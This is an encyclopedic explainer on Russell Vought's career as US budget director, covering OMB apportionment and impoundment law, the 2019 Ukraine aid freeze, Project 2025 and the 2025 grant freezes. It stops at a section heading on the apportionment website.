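# Russell Vought: career, ideas and record as US budget director

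## Who is Russell Vought, and how did he first become budget director?

Russell Vought (pronounced "vote") directs the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, the White House office that prepares the president's budget, releases money to federal agencies and reviews their major regulations. He has held the job twice, both times under Donald Trump. In Trump's first term he became deputy director in early 2018, acting director in January 2019 and director in July 2020. He left with the administration in January 2021. The Senate confirmed him again on 6 February 2025, 53 to 47. Democrats had held the floor all night to delay the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Vought as Budget Chief, Inflaming Spending Fight* (2025).

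He has since been acting head of two other agencies, both of which he had pushed to abolish during Trump's first term. He ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, from February 2025 to August 2026, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which handled foreign aid, from August to November 2025. Between Trump's two terms, he founded a think tank, the Center for Renewing America, and wrote a chapter of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's programme for the next Republican administration.

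Vought rose by working on budget procedure, and much of his career has depended on a few spending rules little known outside Washington.

### How the budget office controls money

OMB employs fewer than 500 people. Its best-known product, the president's annual budget, is only a request, because the Constitution leaves taxing and spending to Congress. Congress's dozen annual funding bills cover only about a third of federal spending, according to Virginia Mercury's *Who is Russ Vought?*, while spending on Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid mostly continues automatically.

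OMB's leverage begins once Congress has passed an appropriation, a law that provides money for a stated purpose and usually for a limited time. Before an agency can spend the money, OMB must apportion it, which means releasing it in portions, by quarter or by project, sometimes with conditions. The agency may sign contracts and award grants (in budget language, "obligate" the money) only up to the amount released. Congress wanted this step so that agencies would not spend a year's funds by spring and come back for more, according to *Office of Management and Budget—Application of the Impoundment Control Act* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. But OMB can also withhold money at this step, and money that an agency has not obligated by the deadline expires.

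Impoundment means withholding or delaying money that Congress has appropriated. Presidents did it for a long time without much trouble. Thomas Jefferson reported in 1803 that $50,000 for gunboats remained unspent because peace on the Mississippi had removed the urgency. Richard Nixon went further and withheld billions from programmes he opposed. Courts ruled against him in several cases, and Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974. Until then, no statute had expressly limited how long a president could hold money back. *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the law's history.

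The act allows the president to defer spending or propose rescinding it. A deferral delays spending within the fiscal year, and is allowed only to provide for contingencies, to capture savings or where another law specifically permits it. A rescission cancels spending permanently. The president may request one for any policy reason, but only Congress can grant it. He sends Congress a "special message" giving the amount and the reason, and OMB may then withhold the money for 45 days. If Congress has not passed a bill cancelling the money by then, OMB must release it to the agency. Long recesses don't count towards the 45 days, so the hold can last much longer. Senate debate on the bill is limited to ten hours, so it can pass without the three-fifths vote that most legislation needs.

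The act's weak part is enforcement. GAO (2025) explains that the agency reviews every special message and that its head may sue if a president impounds money illegally. GAO's head brought one such suit in 1975, and both sides dropped it after the government began releasing the money. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the power to sue remains legally unsettled. Vought and his allies would later argue that the whole act is unconstitutional, but in Trump's first term they mostly worked within it or around it.

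### From the Senate mailroom to Heritage Action

After graduating from Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, Vought moved to Washington and in 1999 took a job in the mailroom of Phil Gramm, a Republican senator from Texas. Gramm wanted lawmakers to ask whether each federal dollar improved the life of someone like Dickey Flatt, a printer he knew in Texas, and he usually thought it did not. Vought later credited Gramm with laying the "conservative foundation" for the rest of his life. The fullest account of these years is a profile by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, based on recordings, documents and interviews with former colleagues, many of them unnamed.

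Vought adopted a version of Gramm's test. At his confirmation hearing, he told senators that he judged spending by whether it helped "wagon pullers" like his parents, an electrician and a schoolteacher, who had "worked long hours to pay for the Government in their lives" (Senate Budget Committee, *Nomination of Russell T. Vought, of Virginia, to Be Deputy Director*, 2017). Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, pointed out that other people's taxes had paid Vought's mother's salary when she taught in public schools.

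Vought studied law at night and earned his degree from George Washington University in 2004. He then worked for Jeb Hensarling, a Texas congressman close to Gramm, and helped draft the Family Budget Protection Act, a proposal to cut $1.8 trillion from entitlement programmes. He next became budget director, and later executive director, of the Republican Study Committee, the caucus of House conservatives. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, he helped develop Operation Offset, a plan to pay for disaster relief with cuts elsewhere. In December 2008 Mike Pence made him policy director of the House Republican Conference, the organisation of all House Republicans, which Pence chaired.

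In that job Vought worked with the party's leaders, and he became disillusioned. Republicans who campaigned on balanced budgets were voting for bills full of corporate giveaways and local projects, and he felt they were deceiving their voters. He later said that any opinion he heard in the leadership room was "95% wrong". A former colleague told ProPublica that Vought saw Republican leaders as a bigger impediment to conservative causes than Democrats. That view has some logic, because only Republicans had promised smaller budgets and had voters who might punish them for breaking that promise.

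In 2010, after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, Vought left to help start Heritage Action for America. The group's purpose was to get Republican lawmakers to vote for the policies that its parent, the Heritage Foundation, set out in its papers. It published a scorecard rating each member's votes on key bills, and by 2017 Vought was helping to manage some 17,000 volunteers. When Senator Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee, voted for a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, Vought reportedly came up with a mailer showing Corker beside Obama, Vladimir Putin and the Iranian president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, asked Heritage's donors to stop funding the group.

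The largest of these campaigns came in 2013. Heritage Action wanted Republicans to reject any bill to keep the government open unless it also defunded the Affordable Care Act. Vought and his colleagues toured the country to promote the plan, and the group spent millions of dollars on advertising and lobbying. Enough Republicans went along to shut down the government for 16 days. Their leaders then made a deal that reopened it and left the health law intact.

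The shutdown failed to defund the law, but that does not seem to have put Vought off the tactic. When Kaine asked him in 2017 whether a shutdown could ever be good, he first said that the country should stop having shutdowns, then said that one that ended the yearly brinkmanship "would not necessarily be a bad one". Kaine replied that he would vote against any budget nominee who left open that possibility.

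### Deputy director

Heritage Action was critical of Trump at first, and its chief executive called him a "clown" on television in 2015. After the election, though, Vought became a senior adviser at OMB, where he had wanted to work since his days with Gramm. He has said he planned to help with the transition and then train as a pastor. Instead he helped Mick Mulvaney, Trump's first budget director, assemble the administration's first budget, and in the spring of 2017 Trump nominated him as Mulvaney's deputy.

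At the hearing that June, Senator Bernie Sanders attacked the budget for cutting programmes for working families by about $2.5 trillion over ten years while giving, by his count, $3 trillion in tax breaks to the richest 1 percent. In reply, Vought compared the federal budget to a family's and defended the repeal of the estate tax. He argued to other Democrats on the committee that a growing economy was the best way to get people into jobs, and that the government could no longer afford ineffective programmes. He also said that the national debt, then nearly $20 trillion, would "eventually wreck our country". Yet when Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether he would close a single tax break to reduce it, he said no. He would close tax breaks only to pay for other tax cuts.

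The exchange that made news was about an article Vought had written in January 2016 for The Resurgent, a conservative website. In it he defended Wheaton College in its dispute with Larycia Hawkins, a professor who had said that Christians and Muslims worship the same God. Vought wrote that the problem with Islam was more than a "deficient theology". He argued that Muslims did not know God because they had rejected Jesus, and that "they stand condemned". Sanders called this hateful and Islamophobic, asked whether Jews stood condemned too, and said he would vote against Vought. Vought answered that he had been defending his old college's statement of faith, and that as a Christian he thought all people were "worthy of dignity and respect regardless of their religious beliefs".

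GBH (2017) reported that Christian organisations denounced the questioning as a religious test for public office, which the Constitution forbids. Christianity Today (2017) noted that Sanders had gone well beyond the Hawkins affair. Americans are evenly divided over whether Christians and Muslims worship the same God, but the belief that salvation comes only through Christ is settled doctrine for orthodox Christians. Van Hollen said the issue was whether a man who publicly told people of other religions that they stood condemned could keep the trust of the whole public, and that nobody was questioning Vought's faith. His objection is stronger because it concerns how an official treats citizens rather than what he believes.

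The nomination then stalled for months for an unrelated reason. John Cornyn, a senior Republican from Texas, blocked it to get more disaster relief for his state after Hurricane Harvey, according to The Hill's *Senate confirms Trump's OMB deputy*. The Senate voted on 28 February 2018 and split 49 to 49, with two Republicans absent. Pence, who could now break ties as vice president, cast the deciding vote to confirm Vought. Roll Call's *Mike Pence Breaks Another Tie Senate Vote* (2018) counted it as his ninth tie-breaking vote.

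Vought was already working on a plan to reorganise the whole government, as Trump had ordered in March 2017. Former OMB staff told ProPublica that he initially pushed to eliminate USAID and the CFPB, and wanted to merge the health department and food stamps into a Department of Health and Public Welfare. One former analyst thought the name appealed because "welfare" sounded bad. Cabinet secretaries resisted, and agency lawyers called the White House to ask whether they were really supposed to propose abolishing their own agencies. OMB published the plan in 2018, but little of it took effect. A former senior staffer later described working on it as "writing the first draft of Project 2025."

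### The rescission that failed by one vote

Mark Paoletta, who joined OMB as general counsel in 2018 and became Vought's closest ally there, credits Vought with proposing that the president resume sending Congress special messages under the Impoundment Control Act. No president had done so for well over a decade, and career staff "looked at us like we were crazy", Paoletta recalled. In May 2018 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $15 billion, the largest such request in decades. Nearly $7 billion of it was to come from the Children's Health Insurance Program, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate Rejects Legislation to Rescind Certain CHIP, CMMI Funding* (2018). The request also included cuts to USAID's Ebola response and to loans for car makers.

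In *Senate blocks Trump plan to cut $15B in unused spending*, an Associated Press report, Daly (2018) described the package as mostly symbolic because the government would probably never have spent the leftover money. The House passed the bill, and under the fast-track rules it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 20 June, two days before the 45-day hold ran out, Republican leaders there held the vote open for 90 minutes, expecting a tie that Pence would break. CNN (2018) reported that Richard Burr of North Carolina then unexpectedly voted no. Susan Collins of Maine was also opposed, and the motion to bring up the bill failed, 48 to 50. No president got a rescission bill through by this route until 2025.

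Later that year Paoletta and GAO disagreed over a gap in the law. It did not say whether OMB could hold money until it expired if a president sent a rescission request less than 45 days before the expiration date. Paoletta wrote to GAO in November 2018 that the act set no limit on how late in the fiscal year a president could ask. GAO ruled the next month that a president could not use the hold to let the money expire. They still disagreed when Vought returned to office.

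### Acting director and the border wall

By the end of 2018 Congress was refusing to give Trump the billions he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and part of the government had shut down over it. Vought and Paoletta's solution was for Trump to declare a national emergency and take the money from elsewhere in the government. The account of what happened next comes largely from remarks Paoletta made at a private conservative gathering in 2022, a recording of which ProPublica obtained. According to Paoletta, John Kelly, the White House chief of staff, kept the idea from Trump because "God knows what he'll do". Mulvaney eventually told Trump that Kelly had been blocking him, and within days Trump gave Mulvaney Kelly's job. Kelly did not answer ProPublica's requests for comment.

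Vought became acting director of OMB in January 2019, during the government shutdown. He used the office's discretion to soften the shutdown's effects, allowing the IRS to pay refunds and finding money for food stamps. He also redirected billions of dollars from the Defense Department to the border wall. His budgets proposed more cuts than any in modern history, but Congress almost entirely ignored them. Republican lawmakers did not believe Trump cared about the cuts, and a former OMB legislative aide remembered them asking whether a given cut was just "a Russ Vought thing".

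### The freeze on aid to Ukraine

For fiscal year 2019, Congress had given the Defense Department $250 million, available until 30 September, to train and equip Ukraine's forces. To spend more than half of it, the department had to certify that Ukraine was reforming its defence institutions. It did so on 23 May and sent Congress a list of planned purchases.

In July Trump asked OMB to freeze security aid to Ukraine. The request coincided with a phone call in which he pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to investigate Joe Biden and his son. Vought agreed to hold the money, and Paoletta approved a memo authorising the freeze. Vought later told the commentator Tucker Carlson that his instructions had been to cut the money off "until we can figure out where it's going".

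OMB did this through apportionment. On 25 July it issued a new schedule for the account with a footnote barring the department from committing the remaining money until 5 August, "to determine the best use of such funds". OMB added eight more such footnotes, the last on 10 September. In the one dated 15 August, it mistakenly froze the money until 12 August, a date already past. In the first three footnotes, OMB had stated its understanding that the pause would not stop the Pentagon from spending the money in time. It left that sentence out from 20 August onwards. OMB lifted the freeze on 12 September. By its own figures it had held about $214 million, and it had never sent Congress a special message. Congress had to provide the money again, days before it would have expired, and Ukraine eventually received it.

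OMB argued that it had not impounded any money. GAO accepts that spending is sometimes held up for practical reasons, which it calls programmatic delay, and OMB said its policy review counted as one. It reasoned that if an agency may pause to check that spending complies with a statute, it may also pause to check that spending fits the president's foreign policy. GAO rejected this argument on 16 January 2020 in *Office of Management and Budget—Withholding of Ukraine Security Assistance*. It said a programmatic delay occurs when outside circumstances hold up an agency that is trying to spend, whereas OMB had ordered the Pentagon to stop after its plans were already made. GAO concluded that OMB had deferred the money for policy reasons, which the Impoundment Control Act does not allow. Ukrinform's *Government Accountability Office*, citing CNN, reported that an OMB spokeswoman said the office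 disagreed.

GAO's argument was stronger, because on OMB's reading a president who disliked an appropriation could withhold it for as long as he was still thinking about it, and the 1974 act would restrain very little. But in 2022 GAO cleared OMB over its handling of State Department aid, including military financing for Ukraine. OMB had paused 15 foreign aid accounts for six days in August 2019 and then released the balances at daily and weekly rates. The State Department complained that this harmed its work and that some money expired unspent, but GAO found no evidence that OMB had intended that. GAO also stressed that Congress had left the president wide discretion over military financing, including the choice of countries, as Government Executive (2022) reported.

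The freeze led to Trump's first impeachment. House investigators asked Vought to testify and he refused, calling the inquiry a "sham process that is designed to relitigate the last election". He relied on a letter in which the White House counsel called the inquiry unconstitutional; a federal judge later found the inquiry lawful. At his 2017 hearing he had promised senators that he would be as open as possible with their committee, though he had also said he would take legal advice on what he owed individual members. One of the articles of impeachment named him among the officials whom Trump had pressed to ignore subpoenas. House Democrats chose not to sue to enforce the subpoenas, so Vought never gave his account under oath.

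### Director, and the last months

Trump announced in March 2020 that he would nominate Vought as permanent director. The Senate confirmed him on 20 July, 51 to 45 along party lines, after he had been acting director for eighteen months. According to Vought, Trump told him at the swearing-in that they needed another term because "we finally figured out how to do this".

Trump's first term had gone badly by Vought's own standard. Trump signed trillions of dollars in pandemic relief, and the national debt grew by $7.8 trillion over the four years. Vought put much of the blame on obstruction by civil servants. A former OMB branch chief gave a different account, telling ProPublica that after Paoletta arrived, political appointees took ordinary objections as proof of a "leftist-leaning agenda".

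Vought's remedy was Schedule F, a job category that Trump created by executive order in October 2020. Career officials normally have legal protection against dismissal. Schedule F would remove most of that protection from those in policy roles, so that a president could fire them much as he fires political appointees. Vought moved to apply it first at OMB, his own office, where he sought to reclassify hundreds of employees, a large share of its small staff. The change had not taken effect when Biden took office on 20 January 2021.

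In those same weeks, members of Biden's transition team accused Vought of deliberately stifling their work, and he denied it. An incoming president needs OMB's analysts early because his first budget is due soon after he takes office.

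## What did he argue for and plan between the two Trump terms?

Shortly before Trump left office in January 2021, Vought told him in the Oval Office that he was about to start an organisation to keep Trump's movement alive and fight Joe Biden's policies. Trump approved and gave him the task of getting conservatives to push back against Black Lives Matter, the movement behind the previous summer's protests over the killing of George Floyd. According to ProPublica, Vought later explained how a budget expert came to take this on: "If I can talk about race, you can talk about race."

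### The Center for Renewing America

Vought announced the Center for Renewing America about a week after Biden's inauguration, along with a sister group, Citizens for Renewing America, to mobilise supporters. The think tank had only eight paid staff by May, but it attracted officials from Trump's first term. They included Jeffrey Clark, who had tried to use the Justice Department to help Trump overturn the 2020 election; Ken Cuccinelli, who had been a senior immigration official; Kash Patel, who would later run the FBI; and Paoletta. Cuccinelli said that working there let him "stake out the outer boundary of reasonable constitutional law".

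Vought first campaigned against critical race theory, an academic theory that racism is built into laws and institutions. He produced an A-to-Z toolkit for fighting it, according to Salon (2023). He also pressed the House Freedom Caucus, the most conservative Republicans in the House, to attach a ban on it to bills that Congress had to pass. In November 2022 he told supporters that Republicans needed a speaker with "a love for the shutdowns", because shutdowns were a chance to save the country. Republicans never shut down the government under Biden, which frustrated Vought.

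In late 2022 the Center published a budget of about 100 pages that proposed nearly $9 trillion in cuts over ten years, but none to Social Security or Medicare. Vought said that families on a budget eat out less before they touch the mortgage. According to Fox News, the plan would cut the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by 30 percent, the Education Department by 25 percent and the FBI by 13 percent, and give transport 10 percent more. The word "woke" appeared 77 times, and Vought called a "woke and weaponized" government the central threat to the country.

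Jessica Riedl, a budget expert at the conservative Manhattan Institute, told ProPublica it was "just silly" to claim that veterans' services, workplace safety and farm subsidies needed enormous cuts for being woke. She said the label was a way to justify cuts that were unpopular on their merits. Vought gave a similar explanation in a private speech in 2023, saying he linked spending to wokeness because "we have to be able to defund agencies".

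The plan's figures also support Riedl. The Fiscal Times' *Trump's Former GOP Budget Director Pushes Plan That Would Slash Spending* reported cuts of $2 trillion to Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, and $400 billion to food stamps, which pay for their groceries. Those cuts would supply more than a quarter of the savings. The plan also assumed economic growth of 3.1 percent in its first year, when the Congressional Budget Office expected 0.3 percent. Casey Mulligan, an economist from Trump's first administration, defended the approach for its symbolism. He said that agencies cost fairly little, but that Washington should take a cut before anyone touched the big benefit programmes.

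### The debt-ceiling fight

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, as the government was nearing its legal borrowing limit of $31.4 trillion. Congress has to raise that limit to pay for spending and tax cuts it has already approved. Jodey Arrington, chairman of the House Budget Committee, said his party was assembling a budget along the lines of Vought's, with $150 billion in cuts. Vought said in Cyprus Mail's *Republican war on woke policies creeps into US debt ceiling debate* (2023) that the bureaucracy was the easiest place to cut under divided government. He estimated that ten years of such cuts would reduce the deficit by only a third.

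Vought advised Republicans to demand that the cuts become law, or else Biden "doesn't get a dime of his debt limit". He argued that this would not cause a default, because the Treasury could use incoming taxes to pay bondholders first and stop other spending. Riedl had studied this as a Senate aide and found it unworkable, and Treasury officials said they could not guarantee every interest payment. Anchorage Daily News' *Republican wonks are trying to get their party not to detonate* (2023) described an increasingly personal quarrel. Riedl said Vought's side could act tough without taking much responsibility for the catastrophe that might follow. Vought replied that people who had "failed to cut spending for the last 20 years" were naturally upset by a different strategy.

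The Treasury never had to try it, because Speaker Kevin McCarthy and Biden made a deal that suspended the debt limit, cut non-defence spending to near its 2022 level and capped its growth at 1 percent for two years. Vought opposed the deal. When Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, called it the first real spending cut he had seen in a decade in Congress, Vought accused him of going over to "the dark side", Fox News reported. The Center had lobbied against McCarthy's election as speaker, and Vought wanted him removed before the House voted him out that October.

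### Radical constitutionalism

Vought set out the theory behind all this in *Renewing American Purpose* (2022), an essay for The American Mind, a journal of the conservative Claremont Institute. He argues that the United States is in a "post constitutional moment". In his view, the Constitution's text has barely changed, but over a century the left has replaced the system it describes with one based on precedent, like England's unwritten constitution. Judges treat the document as "living", and Congress hands its lawmaking to agencies, which answer to committee chairmen more than to the president. Unelected career experts make the decisions, and the president is becoming a figurehead, like the British monarch. Vought concludes that conservatives who defend existing precedents are conserving the new regime.

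In response, Vought wants the right to become "radical constitutionalists" who throw off the legal precedents that have "wrongly developed over the last two hundred years" and ask how the founders would have fought back against other branches. The law professors Prakash and Sunstein (2025) quoted this appeal near the start of a study of radical constitutional change. Vought also blames conservative judges. In a 2024 speech, he called the Federalist Society, the legal network that had supplied many of Trump's judges, a "Praetorian Guard" for the existing order.

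The essay gives the example of the Center's argument that migrants and drug cartels crossing the Mexican border amounted to an invasion. The Constitution bars states from waging war unless they are invaded, so the Center argued that governors could detain and return migrants without federal help. Vought complains that conservative lawyers resisted the idea merely because it was new. He later said that he and Cuccinelli had given Arizona's attorney general, Mark Brnovich, a draft opinion making this argument. Brnovich, who issued such an opinion in February 2022, told ProPublica that he and his own lawyers had written it after a state legislator formally asked for one.

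Vought's history is shaky in places. He writes that in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) Chief Justice John Marshall sided with Thomas Jefferson by finding that the government did not have to deliver William Marbury's commission as a judge. Marshall held that Marbury had a right to the commission, but that the Supreme Court lacked jurisdiction to order its delivery. Vought's larger point, that Marshall feared Jefferson would ignore an order, is a common reading of the case.

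A bigger difficulty is that the plans Vought went on to write mostly strengthen the president, although he relies on James Madison, who wanted each branch to resist encroachment by the others. On that principle, Congress should guard its control of spending as jealously as the president guards his control of agencies. Vought does want a livelier Congress, with real debates and stronger ordinary members.

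### Christian nationalism

Vought also thinks the country has lost a religious consensus. In a March 2021 Newsweek essay, he defended the term "Christian nationalism". The essay is excerpted in Hot Air's *Is there anything actually wrong with "Christian nationalism"?* (2021) and in *Russell Vought On Christian Nationalism* (2024), a file compiled by the Democratic research group American Bridge. He argues that a nation shares a religious heritage, which in America is Christian, while the state is a government that must protect everyone's liberty of conscience. He accepts "an institutional separation between church and state" but wants Christianity to keep influencing both government and society. Defined this way, he writes, the term is "rather benign and useful".

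He was blunter with Christian audiences. "We were meant to be a Christian nation," he told a prayer group in 2022, according to Religion News Service (2025). The essay does not specify how much the government should do to restore that heritage. The conservative columnist George Will, from whom Vought took the word "soulcraft", told a reporter that nearly all governments shape character through what their laws encourage or forbid. In ChurchLeaders' *OMB's Russell Vought, the Christian 'Nation-ist' Driving Project 2025 and DOGE*, Will objects that Vought seems to want the government to shape character consciously and explicitly, which Will thinks is unhealthy.

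### The Project 2025 chapter

Project 2025's handbook, *Mandate for Leadership*, came out in April 2023 and runs to about 900 pages. Vought wrote its second chapter, *Executive Office of the President of the United States*, on the offices that work directly for the president. He starts from the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which vest "the executive power" in a president. He reasons that because this power does not belong to departments or their staff, the president's agenda should prevail over theirs. He writes that a president needs the "boldness to bend or break the bureaucracy to the presidential will" and the "self-denial" to send power back to families, churches and states. He gives far more detail about controlling the bureaucracy than about sending power back.

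Most of the detail concerns OMB, which he compares to air-traffic control because it can ground other agencies' plans. He wants its director to be the closest approximation of "the President's mind" on policy rather than an ambassador for OMB's staff. He also argues that OMB should take part in all White House policy discussions, even when they don't involve money, and that its general counsel should be "creative and fearless" in challenging legal precedents that protect the status quo.

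His most concrete demand is that political appointees sign apportionments, OMB's releases of money to agencies. Career officials used to sign nearly all of them. Trump's first administration gave the job to appointees, and Biden's gave it back to career officials. Vought writes that no president should choose a director who is unwilling to return the job to appointees or to use the power aggressively. He would also divide OMB's six budget divisions into smaller ones so that more appointees could supervise them. He would require an agency that chose to do something costly to find savings elsewhere, a rule he calls administrative pay-as-you-go. He would also use federal contracts to discourage "woke policies in corporate America".

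On regulation, he proposed keeping the 1993 executive order that governs OMB's reviews but extending it to agencies that Congress made independent of the president, such as financial regulators. He also wanted reviews of significant guidance documents, more money and staff for the reviewers, and several new laws to restrain agencies. He went further on television, where he called the whole notion of independent agencies "anathema" to the Constitution, according to ABC News' *Russell Vought, a Project 2025 architect, is ready to shock Washington*. Critics warned that without independence the Justice Department could become a weapon against a president's enemies.

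In the rest of the chapter, Vought applies the same idea to other White House offices. He argues that the National Security Council should send non-essential staff on loan back to their agencies on the first day, close units that do not fit the president's agenda, and review promotions of generals and admirals for a focus on matters such as climate change. He wants the president to reject climate assessments prepared under Biden, if necessary, and to stop using the "social cost of carbon", an estimate of the damage each tonne of emissions does. The Council on Environmental Quality would rewrite its rules so that reviews of new projects no longer counted cumulative effects. He would abolish Biden's Gender Policy Council and appoint an adviser on "life and family". A political appointee would run the drug-policy office's budget.

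### May a president refuse to spend?

Vought's chapter never mentions impoundment (Fortune, 2024), but his allies argued for it separately. In the summer of 2024, the Center invited congressional aides to its offices, where Paoletta told them that the Impoundment Control Act was unconstitutional. He said a president may not spend more than Congress appropriates but may spend far less. Paoletta later added that Congress passes laws piecemeal, "often with conflicting purposes and demands", and leaves the president to reconcile them. Vought argued from history, describing impoundment as one of the "concepts that ruled until Nixon". Trump had already endorsed impoundment in his campaign platform.

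Jefferson's gunboats, the favourite example, are a weak precedent for refusing to spend money when Congress has given the president no choice. Congress had authorised Jefferson to build up to fifteen boats, so he was using discretion it had given him when he held off building any.

The best-known reply came from William Rehnquist, later a conservative chief justice, who wrote in 1969 as an official in Nixon's Justice Department that a presidential power to impound was "supported by neither reason nor precedent". His opinion carries extra weight because he was working for a president who stood to gain from that power. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), one of the cases that Nixon's administration lost, the Supreme Court held that the administration could not hand out less than the full sums Congress had authorised for sewage works. The justices relied on that law's wording, however, so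 they did not settle whether the Constitution gives presidents a power to impound, and Paoletta's side can fairly call that question open.

Most legal scholars don't think this is a close question. They read the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" as a duty to spend what Congress appropriates. Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, told ProPublica that the matter is "not a debate". Paoletta's point about conflicting laws has some force when two laws conflict, but it doesn't explain why a president could ignore a single clear instruction. His theory would also give presidents a power stronger than the veto. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, but it would have no veto to override if a president signed a spending bill and then withheld half the money.

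### Draft orders and the "trauma" speech

In his second, less public role in Project 2025, Vought led the team drafting the executive orders, regulations and memos a new administration would need to carry out its policies, along with what the Associated Press called a "180-Day Transition Playbook". Much of what is known about this work comes from the Centre for Climate Reporting's *Undercover in Project 2025*, for which two men posing as relatives of a rich donor filmed him in a Washington hotel suite in July 2024. He told them his team was working on about 350 documents and he spent 80 percent of his time on plans to "take control of these bureaucracies". The plans covered impoundment, mass deportation and ending agencies' independence. An aide said the team would avoid sending the drafts to officials' work email, where journalists could request them. A spokeswoman for Vought's Center for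 Renewing America replied that none of this was secret.

Vought had a reason to exaggerate, because he thought he was talking to donors, but he had told his own supporters much the same thing that year: "We are writing the actual executive orders."

Vought also wanted the legal arguments ready in advance, so the Center set out to build a "shadow" version of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on what the law allows. He said he did not want Trump to lose time arguing about "whether something is legal or doable or moral". One subject was the Insurrection Act, which lets presidents use troops for law enforcement at home. Vought thought Trump should have been able to use it against the 2020 unrest, and he did not want military leaders or government lawyers to stand in the way next time. A lawyer who had served in the real office under an earlier Republican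 president told ProPublica that filling it with loyalists to approve whatever the White House wanted would be "quite dangerous".

His most quoted remark comes from a private speech at a Center event in 2023, video of which ProPublica and the newsroom Documented published in October 2024. "We want the bureaucrats to be traumatically affected," he said, so that they would not want to go to work in the morning. He then said he wanted to shut down their funding so that the EPA could not afford to write rules against the energy industry, and added, "We want to put them in trauma." The remark seems more deliberate in context, because demoralising staff was part of the same plan as cutting budgets and reviving Schedule F, all of which would leave regulators less able to regulate. Vought did not respond to ProPublica's questions about the speech.

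### Trump's disavowal

By the summer of 2024, Democrats were using Project 2025 against Trump, and polls showed that most Americans opposed its most aggressive proposals. Trump said he knew "nothing" about the project and called some of its ideas "absolutely ridiculous and abysmal". His campaign said it would welcome the project's demise. The project's director, Paul Dans, stepped down at the end of July, and Donald Trump Jr. reportedly drew up a list of people to keep out of the next administration, including several leading contributors to the project.

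Trump's disavowals of Project 2025 did not worry Vought. He told the undercover reporters that Trump was "running against the brand", not against any person or policy, and KEYT reported that he called the disavowals "graduate-level politics". He had reason to think so, because in May Trump and the Republican National Committee had made him policy director for the party's platform, and he said the campaign had asked him to speak to journalists about Trump's plans. A former campaign official told ProPublica that Vought was "the one person at Project 2025" the campaign could talk to.

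Trump won the election on 5 November. About a week later he announced the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a cost-cutting effort under Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy. Within two days of the announcement, Vought met both men at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On 22 November Trump nominated Vought to run OMB again.

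## How has he used control of federal spending since 2025?

At two Senate hearings in January 2025, Democrats pressed Vought on whether he would spend the money Congress appropriated. He told the Homeland Security committee on 15 January that Trump had campaigned on the view that the Impoundment Control Act was unconstitutional, and said he shared that view. He said the administration's lawyers would have to review the question, and he would not promise to release everything Congress had provided.

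Democrats could delay his confirmation but not prevent it, because a nominee needs only a simple majority. They boycotted the Budget Committee's vote on 30 January, which Republicans won 11 to 0, and then held the Senate floor overnight to use up the thirty hours of debate allowed. During the final roll call on 6 February, some Democrats tried to explain their votes and the presiding Republican gavelled them down. Susan Collins, who had just become chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, was among the 53 senators who voted for Vought. When she later called his cuts illegal, Democrats replied that she should have expected them, according to Associated Press' *Susan Collins breaks with Trump on ‘illegal’ last-minute spending cuts* (2026).

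### The memo that froze federal grants

By the time of the vote, OMB had already tried the largest freeze of the term. On 27 January it sent agencies a memo telling them to pause nearly all federal grants and loans by 5 p.m. the next day, while they checked whether the spending complied with Trump's executive orders. The memo exempted Social Security, Medicare and aid paid directly to individuals, but it left states, universities and charities unsure which funds they could still use. Some states could not get into the system that pays for Medicaid. A federal judge in Washington, Loren AliKhan, halted the freeze minutes before it was due to begin.

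OMB withdrew the memo on 29 January. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, then wrote that this rescinded only the memo, not the freeze. A second judge, John McConnell in Rhode Island, treated her statement as evidence that OMB had withdrawn the memo to evade the courts. He blocked the freeze in the states that had sued, and in February he found that the administration had not fully obeyed his order.

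Vought did not sign the memo, because Matthew Vaeth, a career official, was acting director until the Senate voted on Vought's nomination. There is a good deal of evidence that Vought conceived it, though much of it is circumstantial. He had spent the previous year supervising draft orders and memos for this purpose, and his ally Paoletta was back as OMB's general counsel. The memo also condemned spending on "Marxist equity", much as Vought's 2022 budget had condemned "woke" programmes. Senate Democrats attributed the memo to him and cited it as their reason for boycotting the committee vote.

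### Holding money through apportionment

A blanket freeze was easy to challenge because it came in a single public document. OMB's ordinary control over apportionment, the process by which it releases appropriated money to agencies, was harder to see. OMB could release money late, or require an agency to agree on a spending plan with it first, while the deadline for using the money approached.

On 30 June 2025, a day before states expected nearly $7 billion for after-school programmes, teacher training and English lessons, the Education Department told them the money was under review. OMB said that earlier grants had gone to a "radical leftwing agenda". Ten Republican senators wrote to Vought asking him to release the money, and he had done so by 25 July. On 29 July, an OMB footnote limited the National Institutes of Health to paying salaries and running costs, which would have stopped new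 research grants for the rest of the fiscal year. The White House reversed that within hours of the news getting out.

Republican objections or press attention ended both holds without a court order. Programmes with less support in Congress did worse. GAO ruled in May 2025 that the Transportation Department had illegally withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers, and it later found violations at other agencies. Vought called such rulings "non-events with no consequence". Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* called the refusals to spend during 2025 unprecedented.

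There is no agreed total for the money the administration has withheld. Democrats most often quote a count by Senator Patty Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrats on the two appropriations committees. They counted at least $430 billion in April 2025 and about $410 billion that September. Their count includes money that the administration had frozen, cancelled or was fighting in court to withhold, so it is far larger than the amount that expired unspent. GAO rules on one programme at a time and has published no comparable total.

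### The apportionment website

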